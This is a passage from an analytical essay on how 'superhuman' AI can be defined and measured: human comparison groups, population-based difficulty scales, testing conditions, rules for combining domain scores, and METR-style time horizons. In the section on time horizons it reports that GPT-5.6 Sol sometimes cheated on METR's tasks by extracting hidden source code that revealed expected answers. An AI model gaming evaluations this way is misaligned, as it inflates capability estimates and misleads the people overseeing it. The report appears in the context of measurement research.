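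They considered a stricter threshold, the highest human score in each faculty, but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The maximum depends on a single person, and it tends to rise as researchers test more people. If scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as IQ scores do, the best of 100 people will score about 138 on average, the best of 1,000 about 149, and the best of 10,000 about 158. A system that scores 145 could therefore be "better than every human tested" in a small study but not in a larger one. The 99th percentile is about 135 however many people take part, although researchers need a large sample to estimate it well.

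The main weakness of this reference population is that it contains few specialists. A representative sample of 1,000 educated adults would probably include fewer than ten doctors. A system that knew more medicine than everyone except the doctors would score at or above the 99th percentile for medical knowledge, but patients would still be better off asking a doctor. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample can capture the full range of human ability and would want further evidence before drawing conclusions from scores at the 99th percentile.

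Educated adults are a sensible comparison group for testing whether a system has the abilities most people rely on, but a poor one for deciding whether it is superhuman at skilled work. The "skilled adults" of the earlier DeepMind scheme suit that purpose better. The new framework is still a plan. The paper's profiles are of imaginary systems, and good tests for several faculties, including attention and learning, do not yet exist.

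### A scale based on the world's population

Romero and colleagues want to compare AI systems with everyone alive. They put the difficulty of a question on a scale defined by the share p of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

L = −log<sub>B</sub>(p)

The base B sets the size of each step. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and so on. This scale separates rare abilities better than percentiles do. For example, the 99th and 99.99th percentiles look almost the same, but they are two levels apart on this scale.

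Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimate p in several steps:

1. They collect questions with known human success rates from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and a free set of reasoning tests called ICAR.
2. A language model rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 5.
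3. Other language models read the question, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate, and estimate how many people in the whole world would succeed.
4. Romero and colleagues convert these estimates into difficulty levels and compare them with the ratings from step 2 to find a suitable base for each type of ability.

In one PISA question, students calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps and a formula. Nineteen per cent of the 15-year-olds who took the test answered correctly. To estimate the percentage of all people who would answer correctly, a language model has to allow for people who never went to school, adults who have forgotten their algebra, and differences in age and health.

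#### How well the estimates work

Romero and colleagues checked the method on a smaller problem whose answer they knew. They gave language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger people or a single country, and asked for the rate among everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup gave an error of about 7 points, so the models' adjustments helped.

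On TIMSS, which children in dozens of countries take, the average error was 12 to 16 points. Using the subgroup's rate unchanged would have given an error of 13, so the models added little or nothing. Their estimates were also worse at ranking questions by difficulty. The correlation between the estimates and the real results was about 0.59 in a group of mostly Western countries, including the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

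Romero and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the method responds to cultural distance rather than failing at random. That may explain the errors, but they are still serious because most people live outside the Western countries where the method worked best. The successful test on ICAR also provides little evidence about the world population, because most of the people in its main sample were students and about three quarters lived in the United States.

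The final estimates also depend on which language model makes them. On ICAR questions, DeepSeek V3.1's estimates for the world differed from the test-takers' actual success rates by an average of 17 percentage points, and Grok 3's by 34. The world's real success rate may well differ from the test-takers', but nobody knows which model's estimates are closer to it. The questions or their published results may also have been in a model's training data. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the models have Western biases, which could carry over to a scale built from their estimates.

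#### Why the steps differ in size

An earlier version of the scale used a base of 10 for every ability. Romero and colleagues found that the best base ranged from about 1.3 for spatial reasoning to 32 for "volume", which reflects how long a task takes. On their interpretation, about one person in two could manage a level 3 spatial task, but only one in 33,000 could manage a level 3 volume task. Comparing unadjusted levels across abilities would therefore be very misleading.

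The new bases are rough estimates, because Romero and colleagues found each one by fitting a straight line to at most five averages. For comprehension, the line accounted for only 43 per cent of the variation between those averages. For social reasoning, questions with higher ratings even appeared easier, probably because there were too few difficult ones.

Comparing a system with everyone also lowers the standard, because the world's population includes babies and people with dementia. A system could outperform half of humanity and still do worse than most healthy adults. Romero and colleagues recognise this, but argue that the choice of population matters less once the scale is fixed, because researchers can then place any group on it, such as doctors or university students. This is a good reason to want such a scale, provided that better human data eventually replaces the estimates from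 language models. Even then, a scale based on the share of people who succeed cannot measure anything beyond the point where no living person can succeed.

### Tools, time, practice and colleagues

After choosing the people, researchers have to decide what help to allow them. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same instructions and tools as the AI system. If only the system can search the internet during a history test, for example, its score reflects how well it searches, while people have to rely on memory.

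Morris and colleagues suggest that the tools people should have in a comparison may depend on the task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a person driving a car that has modern safety features, because that is the realistic alternative. The person might have help that the AI system doesn't, but this comparison is a better guide to which car should be on the road. The tools can't include the AI system itself, however, because people could then match it by copying its answers, and it could never count as superhuman.

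Some advantages cannot be equalised. For example, human candidates take the bar exam without books, while GPT-4 had trained on an enormous amount of text, which Martínez describes as effectively an open-book exam. Researchers can't remove that knowledge from a model, but they could let people consult legal texts and report both scores.

Time can matter just as much. Kang and colleagues showed 960 images with questions to 120 people, using four procedures. For comparison, they simplified every question to a choice between two answers, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

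| How long people saw the image | When they saw the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | After the image | 75.8% |
| As long as they liked | Before the image | 81.0% |

Of 20 AI models, 13 outscored people who had only a glimpse of the image before seeing the question, but only six outscored people who read the question first and took their time. Whether the other seven models counted as "superhuman" therefore depended on how the people were tested, which almost no benchmark paper reports. Kang and colleagues recommend the slower procedure as the standard because it is closest to how researchers test models.

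Even those people could have scored higher if they had been able to zoom in. They got 60.6 per cent right on V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, while the benchmark's original paper reported a human score of 98.95 per cent. The two scores used different sets of questions and answer formats, but the lack of a magnifying tool could explain much of the gap.

Practice is harder to match. People usually study for months before a bar exam, whereas the people who tried the ARC-AGI puzzles had no special preparation. For a language model, the closest equivalent to last-minute practice is a prompt with worked examples. When Martínez gave GPT-4 the bar exam's multiple-choice questions with only a request to answer them, it got 70.9 per cent right. With detailed instructions and sample answers, it got 79.5 per cent. Among people who had passed the exam, those scores would be at the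 48th and 82nd percentiles for this part.

The people using a system may also lack practice. Morris and colleagues thought that DALL-E 2, which they rated Expert, might be only Competent in ordinary use because most users couldn't write prompts that brought out its best work. A percentile obtained by experienced testers may therefore overstate how well the system performs for the public.

People often work together, and a group can be more accurate than its members. Suppose three radiologists each make the right diagnosis 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent. Their majority vote will be right 89.6 per cent of the time, so a program with 85 per cent accuracy would beat each radiologist but lose to the panel. In practice the vote would help less, because difficult X-rays tend to mislead several radiologists at once, and a panel costs three times as much as one radiologist.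 A hospital that already has two or three doctors read each X-ray should still compare the program with that arrangement, and other buyers might need to compare a system with a whole team or company. The four radiologists compared with CheXNet worked separately, without the patients' histories or the side-view X-rays that some diagnoses require. Even if the program had clearly beaten all four, that would not have shown that it was better than a hospital's usual practice.

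## What superhuman means across many domains

A comparison between an AI and humans in one domain is well defined once we choose which people to compare it with and under what conditions. But an AI that beats the best people in one domain may lose to beginners in another, so anyone who calls it superhuman without naming a domain has to decide how to combine its results across domains.

### "All" and "virtually all"

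*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must therefore surpass the best person at each activity, who will usually be someone different each time. A machine that outdid every mathematician but wrote worse novels than the best novelist would not meet this definition.

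Good used the definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. This step requires superhuman ability in only one domain, machine design. A machine that surpassed every engineer in that domain could design better machines even if it wrote novels badly.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later relaxed the requirement of "all". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that is far smarter than the best human minds in almost every field, and names social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The later definition is better known but vaguer, because it lists no required abilities and does not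 specify which humans the intellect must outperform.

A system can be superhuman in "virtually all" domains and still fall short in some, but whether it meets that standard depends on how people count domains. Suppose an examiner divides intellectual work into 20 domains and a system is superhuman in all of them except medicine. That is 95 per cent, which most people would accept as virtually all. If the examiner counts ten medical specialties separately, the share falls to 19 out of 29, or 66 per cent. If the examiner instead keeps medicine as one domain but splits games into 100 domains, the share rises to 118 out of 119, or 99 per cent.

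The phrase "of interest" usefully excludes the patternless problems behind the no-free-lunch theorem. But people disagree about what is interesting, and they change their minds. Offices once employed people to do sums all day, and that skill lost most of its value when machines took over. If evaluators drop each domain soon after machines surpass humans in it, no system will ever look superhuman in the domains that remain.

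### Better at everything

One way to avoid these choices is to require a system to be better than the best human at every task. Such a system would score higher overall however the tasks were weighted. Hardly any system could meet this standard, though, because people already do some things perfectly, such as playing tic-tac-toe.

For Yudkowsky, a superintelligence must be strongly superhuman in every cognitive domain, or optimal in those where it is not. This exception is easy to apply to tic-tac-toe and draughts, where researchers have worked out perfect play, but hard to apply to writing novels, because nobody knows what an optimal novel would be.

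Yudkowsky also expects a superintelligence to be efficient relative to every person and group. For example, nobody should be able to predict that its estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun will be 10 per cent too low. The condition applies in every domain, so one weakness as predictable as KataGo's would disqualify a system.

Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, sets a standard that allows ties. A superhuman general AI must outperform a representative human in at least one game and must not be outperformed in any. Experts must also judge that it never plays worse than the average person. Ismail proves that no AI can meet even this standard if the human can read the AI's program and always chooses the best reply to it, while the AI cannot predict the human.

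The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Continuing makes the total prize bigger, but whoever stops gets the larger share. The player with the last turn does better by stopping, so the other player does better by stopping one turn earlier, and so on back to the first turn. Two perfectly calculating players would therefore stop at once and earn very little. In experiments with long versions of the game, most people continue for a while and earn more, so an AI that nearly always stops at once does worse than the average person. If an AI does continue, a human who has read its program can stop just before it would and take the larger share.

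Assuming that the human can read the program is very generous, since nobody can work out a neural network's next move from its billions of numbers. The proof is more useful as a warning about the standard. If no game counts more than another, a single obscure game can disqualify a system that wins at everything else.

### How the rule changes the result

Any looser standard lets a system make up for losses in one domain with wins in another, so the standard needs a rule for combining results. Suppose examiners could express every result as a multiple of the chosen humans' level. System A scores 100 in mathematics, 100 in programming and 0.01 in negotiation. System B scores 1.2 in all three.

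The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by the number of domains. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the nth root for n domains (the cube root for three). The minimum is the lowest score. The table also shows how these results change for A when an examiner splits a domain into two halves with the same score, or adds cooking, where A scores 0.0001 and B again scores 1.2.

| Domains on the list | A's arithmetic mean | A's geometric mean | A's minimum | B on any rule |
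|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, programming, negotiation | 66.7 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics split into algebra and geometry | 75.0 | 10.0 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| Negotiation split into buying and selling | 50.0 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| Cooking added to the original three | 50.0 | 0.32 | 0.0001 | 1.2 |

With the original three domains, A leads on both means and B leads on the minimum. A's abilities are the same in every row, but its geometric mean drops from 4.6 to exactly human level, behind B's, when the examiner counts buying and selling separately. Adding cooking pushes it below human level.

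The minimum stays the same after these splits only because both halves have the same score. Real halves would have different scores, and finer divisions would reveal lower ones. If the examiner kept dividing until every task was its own domain, a minimum above 1 would mean being better than humans at every task, a standard that tic-tac-toe makes impossible to meet.

The arithmetic mean has the opposite fault. A pocket calculator that adds a million times faster than a person and can do nothing else would count as superhuman on any list of fewer than a million domains that includes addition, because its average score would be above 1.

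The ranking by arithmetic mean also depends on which humans define a score of 1 in each domain. If system C scores 4 in law and 1 in medicine, while D scores 1 and 3, C leads by 2.5 to 2. If the examiner then replaces ordinary adults with specialists who are four times as good at law, but leaves the medical comparison alone, C's scores become 1 and 1, D's become 0.25 and 3, and D leads by 1.63 to 1. C leads by the same ratio in both cases on the geometric mean, because the change divides both systems' law scores by four. But C's geometric mean falls from 2 to 1, so whether C counts as superhuman still depends on the choice of humans.

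All these calculations depend on "a hundred times human level" having a meaning. It does for speed or cost, because each has a true zero. Skill at negotiation has none, so an examiner would have to measure something countable instead, such as money saved, and a different substitute could give a different multiple.

The best rule depends partly on whether someone else can cover for the system's weaknesses. A research institute can use A for mathematics and leave the negotiating to people, so A's low score in negotiation matters little. The minimum score is a much better guide for a machine that runs a company alone, because the machine has to do everything and one disastrous contract could cancel out the gains from excellent programming.

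### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Using the CHC model of human abilities, it scores an AI on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 per cent, so a total of 100 per cent means AGI. The weights are equal in order to reward breadth. Researchers have applied this rule to real systems.

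| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

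Both models are far behind those of late 2026, but their results still show how the rule works. The rule is an arithmetic mean with a ceiling. GPT-5 got the full 10 per cent for mathematics, and a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get no more. With the same ceiling, imaginary system A would score 67 per cent and B 100 per cent, which reverses their order under the ordinary arithmetic mean.

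The ceiling prevents a system from reaching AGI through one exceptional ability, but a system could still score 90 per cent while completely lacking an ability that people need every day. GPT-5 lost ten points because it scored zero for long-term memory storage, which covers learning and retaining new things, such as a user's corrections or the plot of a story. Its total would have been zero if the scores had been combined using a geometric mean or a minimum.

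The geometric mean would also rise too sharply after a small gain. If GPT-5 had earned one percentage point for storing memories, its geometric mean would have jumped from 0 to 49 per cent, while the official total would have risen from 57 to 58.

The overall score also depends on how abilities are divided. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing and retrieving long-term memories as two abilities. If they had counted them as one and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61 per cent, a small change due entirely to the grouping.

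The score cannot show that a system is superhuman. Hendrycks and colleagues designed it to measure what educated individuals can typically do, and deliberately left out the combined expertise of all educated people, physical skills, and economic value. They describe the AI systems of 2025 as narrower than educated people overall but far smarter at some specific tasks.

### Degrees of generality

Another option is to report breadth by itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe six levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*.

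| Level | What the system can do | Systems they place there |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 | One task, such as a single game | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A group of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

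AlphaGo ranks near the bottom of a scale that measures how many kinds of task a system handles, not how far it surpasses people, despite its strength at Go. A claim about superhuman general ability would also need a scale for performance, such as the one in DeepMind's Levels of AGI.

Besides generality, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AI systems on autonomy, how much they can affect their surroundings, and the complexity of the goals they can pursue. They report the four results as a profile instead of adding them up. AlphaGo, for example, gets a higher level than ChatGPT-3.5 for autonomy and a lower one for generality. The profile shows both differences but doesn't rank the two systems overall.

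The levels are also broad. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at G.3, though the newer model is ahead on the other three scales. Level G.4 depends on how the examiner counts domains. System A does well in two of its three original domains, but it loses that majority when the examiner splits negotiation into buying and selling, because it then does well in only two of four.

### Outperforming a whole research field

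Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* compares a superintelligence with an organisation instead of an individual. Genewein and colleagues reason that comparing it with one person would be odd because a single AI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. By their definition, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, using only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. At ten times the speed, the AI would have one year to outperform 20,000 experts who had put in a combined 200,000 years of work.

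Genewein and colleagues hold the technology fixed because people with better tools and textbooks can do more, so a system that beat everyone in one decade might not in the next. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with the technology of 2010 would not be enough to build one.

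The date still allows the human side to use computers. In a chess match, the experts could use engines stronger than Deep Blue and would have ten years to improve them. Even a perfect player might draw most of its games against such a team, so the standard may need Yudkowsky's exception for optimal play.

Nobody can assemble these experts, so a real assessment would have to estimate what they could achieve. The best substitute may be a problem that a whole field has worked on for decades. Solving it would be some evidence that an AI meets the standard for that problem, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because mathematicians, for example, do not coordinate their efforts, and few of them spend ten years on a single question.

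In his 1998 paper, Bostrom also considered large groups. He concluded that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and they do much worse than a single human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The organisation in DeepMind's standard would fail Bostrom's definition for the same reasons, but it is still hard to outperform on the single problem assigned to it.

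Genewein and colleagues also describe an alternative called "human obsolescence". Examiners would measure the system's performance alone and then with a large group of people. If the results were virtually identical, people would have nothing left to add. This could be a much higher bar than the first, because an AI might outperform any human organisation and still do better with human help. Strictly, the test should also count systems that do worse with people involved, since people are just as obsolete in that case.

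They prefer the first standard because the second is easy to misunderstand. Even if people could add nothing to the thinking, somebody would still have to use the system to produce results people find worthwhile.

DeepMind's standard is detailed about the human side of the comparison but as vague about breadth as Bostrom's. The system must win on "virtually all" tasks and domains of human activity, and Genewein and colleagues give no rule for counting them.

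They also mention a system that works at the level of a human expert, and no higher, across a broad set of tasks. They would call it a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. It would be superhuman compared with any individual person, though not with the best person in each domain, because no one is an expert in surgery, tax law, structural engineering and everything else it can do.

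The same effect appears well below expert level. Suppose that ten abilities follow normal distributions and that every pair correlates at 0.5, roughly as people's scores on mental tests do. Only one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten, so a system exactly at the median in every ability would be better than ten of every 11 people in at least one.

### The uneven profile of late 2026

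Today's AI systems have profiles much more like A's than B's. In mathematics, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025, matching the world's best high-school students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI has solved or helped to solve dozens of open problems in the last few months of 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, working with the company's internal Claude models. djbinder calls frontier AI superhuman "at finding solutions to open mathematical problems", a properly limited claim that does not cover choosing which problems are worth solving. Some of the recent solutions also came from people working with heavy AI assistance, so those were achievements of humans and AI together.

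In October, OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 per cent of the 372 were full solutions and another 27 per cent solved special cases. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Overall, the model fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it received, none of which had previously been solved by a human.

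Humans were bound to score zero because OpenAI chose problems that nobody had solved, so an AI could only match or beat them. A test built from things people have already achieved has the opposite bias, because an AI can at best match them.

For example, examiners could ask a model to invent a method for training AI that works as well as a recent human one it has not seen. People would begin with full marks, because they had already invented such a method. The model's answers would be harder to check than proofs, because measuring the gain from a training method requires an expensive experiment each time, while a computer can check a formal proof cheaply. According to Leech and colleagues, 42 per cent of OpenAI's results came with a complete formal proof. Cheap checking may partly explain why AI has done so well in mathematics.

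Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) offer a related explanation in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, arguing that AI improves fastest where training data and tests are plentiful. Text on the internet records what people concluded but seldom how they noticed a mistake, changed their approach or judged someone's mood, so models learn these abilities less reliably. They asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but often filled the page with illegal positions. They had already loaded chess software that could have checked the positions, but did not use it for this. Mineault and colleagues expect newer models to avoid this particular failure.

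Figures on software tasks show that a model's abilities can be uneven even within one domain. Researchers measure the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. GPT-4 could complete 4-minute tasks half the time, while in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos could complete 16-hour tasks, which are 240 times as long, half the time. Mineault and colleagues measure how quickly success falls as tasks get longer by dividing the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time by the length at which it succeeds half the time.

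We can measure how quickly success falls as tasks get longer by dividing the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time by the length at which it succeeds half the time. This ratio would be about 0.3 if the model had the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. It has been about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and about 0.04 for people. Mythos has an even chance of success on 16-hour tasks, so it would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 3 hours. A person with the same even chance at 16 hours would reach 80 per cent only on tasks of about 40 minutes, but their success would fall more slowly as tasks got longer. If both follow a Weibull distribution, a common type of failure curve, the person would complete about 21 per cent of 160-hour tasks and the model about 3 per cent. The model would be better than this person at short software tasks and worse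 at long ones, so whether it is "superhuman at programming" could depend on the length of the task.

### Incoherent or incomplete

One could conclude that "superhuman AI" is incoherent as a description of a whole system. People can agree on all of A's scores and still disagree about whether A is above human level. No further test would settle the disagreement, because the relevant facts about A are already known.

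Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes a similar case about AGI, arguing that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, tasks and conditions the speaker means. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, human psychological tests and learning efficiency did not, and the result under the economic definition was undetermined without evidence about AI replacing workers. Aguilera Briones concludes that these definitions measure different quantities rather than offering rival estimates of the same one. The findings are limited because one person chose the definitions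 and did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

The other view is that the term is merely incomplete, as "the best all-round athlete" is. The decathlon defines that phrase by specifying ten events and a table for converting times and distances into points. The choice of table is partly arbitrary. When officials revised it in 1985, Daley Thompson's total from the 1984 Olympics moved ahead of Jürgen Hingsen's world record. People argued about the table, but nobody concluded that all-round athletic ability was nonsense. The title is also still meaningful even though specialists can beat a champion decathlete at each event.

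"Superhuman" is better described as incomplete than as incoherent, because some comparisons have the same result however we complete the term. B is above human level under every rule and on every list in the table, which could not happen if the term were incoherent. It would be reasonable to call a system like B "superhuman" without stating the rule, at least for the domains on those lists.

For systems with profiles like A's, including those of late 2026, whether "superhuman" applies depends on the missing details. Defenders of the term sometimes overlook that supplying these details narrows the claim. "Superhuman at finding proofs" is clear and well supported, but it covers only one domain, and someone who hears "superhuman AI" will probably take it to mean much more.

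Aguilera Briones is also right to worry about who decides the details of the definition. The definition of AGI can affect company valuations, contracts and regulation, so the people who write it often have an interest in whether a system qualifies. They can also choose the domains after seeing the scores. A's developer would want to count algebra and geometry as separate domains, and B's developer would want to split negotiation into buying and selling.

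## How far above the best humans, and in what way

Percentiles cannot show how far an AI is above the best humans, because they stop at 100. Measuring that distance requires a scale that continues past the best human score, with units that are still meaningful for scores no person can reach.

### Where population scales run out

IQ scores are ranks, so the size of the population limits how high they can go. Test makers fit them to a normal distribution, so each score corresponds to a degree of rarity. About one person in 44 has an IQ of at least 130, and about one in 32,000 has at least 160. An IQ of 200 corresponds to one person in 76 billion, over nine times the number of people alive. If the distribution held that far, the highest IQ among eight billion people would be about 195. Nobody knows whether it does, because test makers calibrate their tests on a few thousand people at most.

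Romero and colleagues' scale, which is based on the share of the world's population who could answer a question, has a similar upper limit. If each level stands for a power of ten, a question that only one living person could answer is at level 9.9, because 10<sup>9.9</sup> is about eight billion. With the bases they fitted to different abilities, the highest level would be about 87 for spatial reasoning and 6.6 for volume. If nobody could answer a question, the formula gives no finite level, so it cannot distinguish a problem slightly too hard for the best living mathematician from one that is vastly too hard.

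In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455. Taken literally, that score would occur in about one person in 10^39,000. He argues that we would still have no idea what the AI could do. It might even have less general intelligence than an ordinary adult, if it were a bundle of special-purpose programs for answering IQ questions. An IQ of 130 is informative because researchers have followed many people with such scores and know how they tend to do at school and at work. There is no such data for an IQ of 6,455, and a score above the human range is useful only if it predicts success at something.

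### Scales built from tasks

Item response theory, which many exam organisations use, makes such predictions. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from a table of who answered what correctly. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that a test-taker with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>)

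A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. The chance is 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−2</sup>), or 88 per cent, for a test-taker 2 units above the difficulty, and 12 per cent for one 2 units below it. Elo ratings use the same curve, with an opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty.

This scale can extend beyond human ability because no human has to solve the hardest questions. Suppose the best human experts and model A each get half the questions on test X right. Model A gets only 12 per cent of test Y right, so Y is 2 units harder than X. Model B gets half of Y and 12 per cent of test Z right, so Z is 2 units harder than Y. If model C gets half of Z right, it is 4 units above the experts, and the formula predicts that they would get 1.8 per cent of Z right.

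The prediction assumes that the same ability explains success on all three tests. If Z mainly rewards remembering thousands of documents, model C could score 4 units above the experts and still reason worse than they do. Each link in the chain also adds error. The scale has no true zero, so one system cannot have "twice the ability" of another. And if a system solves every question, the method gives it no finite score, because a higher ability would always fit its results better. Examiners then have to write harder questions.

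Epoch AI uses a version of this method to combine many benchmarks into one index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each benchmark has a difficulty, and models that have taken several benchmarks link them, as models A and B do in the example. When Epoch launched the index in 2025, it fixed the units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, much as Celsius fixed his scale with the freezing and boiling points of water. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that not tying scores to an outside unit lets Epoch combine very different benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret.

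Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are at the top of the index in late 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch, which compiles the index, gave these two models and four others real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. A record score on the index therefore shows that a model is ahead of other models, but not that it is better than Epoch's staff at their own jobs.

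### Measuring difficulty in human working time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to understand, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model's own working time doesn't count. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people.

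To set the task lengths, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they could. The original tasks took people between 1 second and 30 hours. One of the short ones, picking out a particular type of file from a list of four, takes 3 seconds, while making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. If several people succeed, the task's length is the geometric mean of their times. The chance that a model with time horizon h completes a task of length t is then:

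P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>β</sup>)

This is item response theory with human time used in place of estimated difficulty. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because models reach 80 per cent success only on tasks about a fifth as long as their horizon, β is about 0.86. With that value, a model would complete 36 per cent of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 12 per cent of tasks ten times as long.

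| Model | Year | Task length at 50 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 2025 | 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 2026 | 11.3 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2026 | About a working week |

The last figure comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The second half of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the doubling time as about 3.6 months. This roughly matches the table, where the increase from 110 minutes to 40 hours is about four and a half doublings between two models that appeared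 about 17 months apart.

The individual values are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the model had solved nearly everything on the test, which left few long tasks for it to fail. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated an interval of 5 to 40 hours and found that the model sometimes cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR counted those attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes would have raised it to more than 270 hours.

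The human times are uncertain too. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but an error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

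The choice of people to compare against matters even more. On a small set of real changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If a model has a 40-hour horizon based on contractors' times, an experienced maintainer could therefore finish the same work in two to eight hours.

### What time horizons assume about longer tasks

Each tenfold increase in the horizon represents a similar gain in ability only if difficulty rises steadily with the time tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They see no reason to assume that difficulty will rise steadily beyond the tasks already tested. Month-long tasks might be barely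 harder for AI than week-long ones, or far harder.

Human time can also be a poor guide to AI success outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies that found this for understanding videos and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with AI companies' own figures for their internal work. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. These gaps show that a horizon of one week is a poor estimate of how much ordinary work a model can do unaided, but they do not show that METR mismeasured its own tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

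Cost is another obstacle. To time five people on a one-year task, METR would have to employ each of them for a year, and some would probably fail. It would have to estimate the task's length instead, as it already does for most of the longest tasks.

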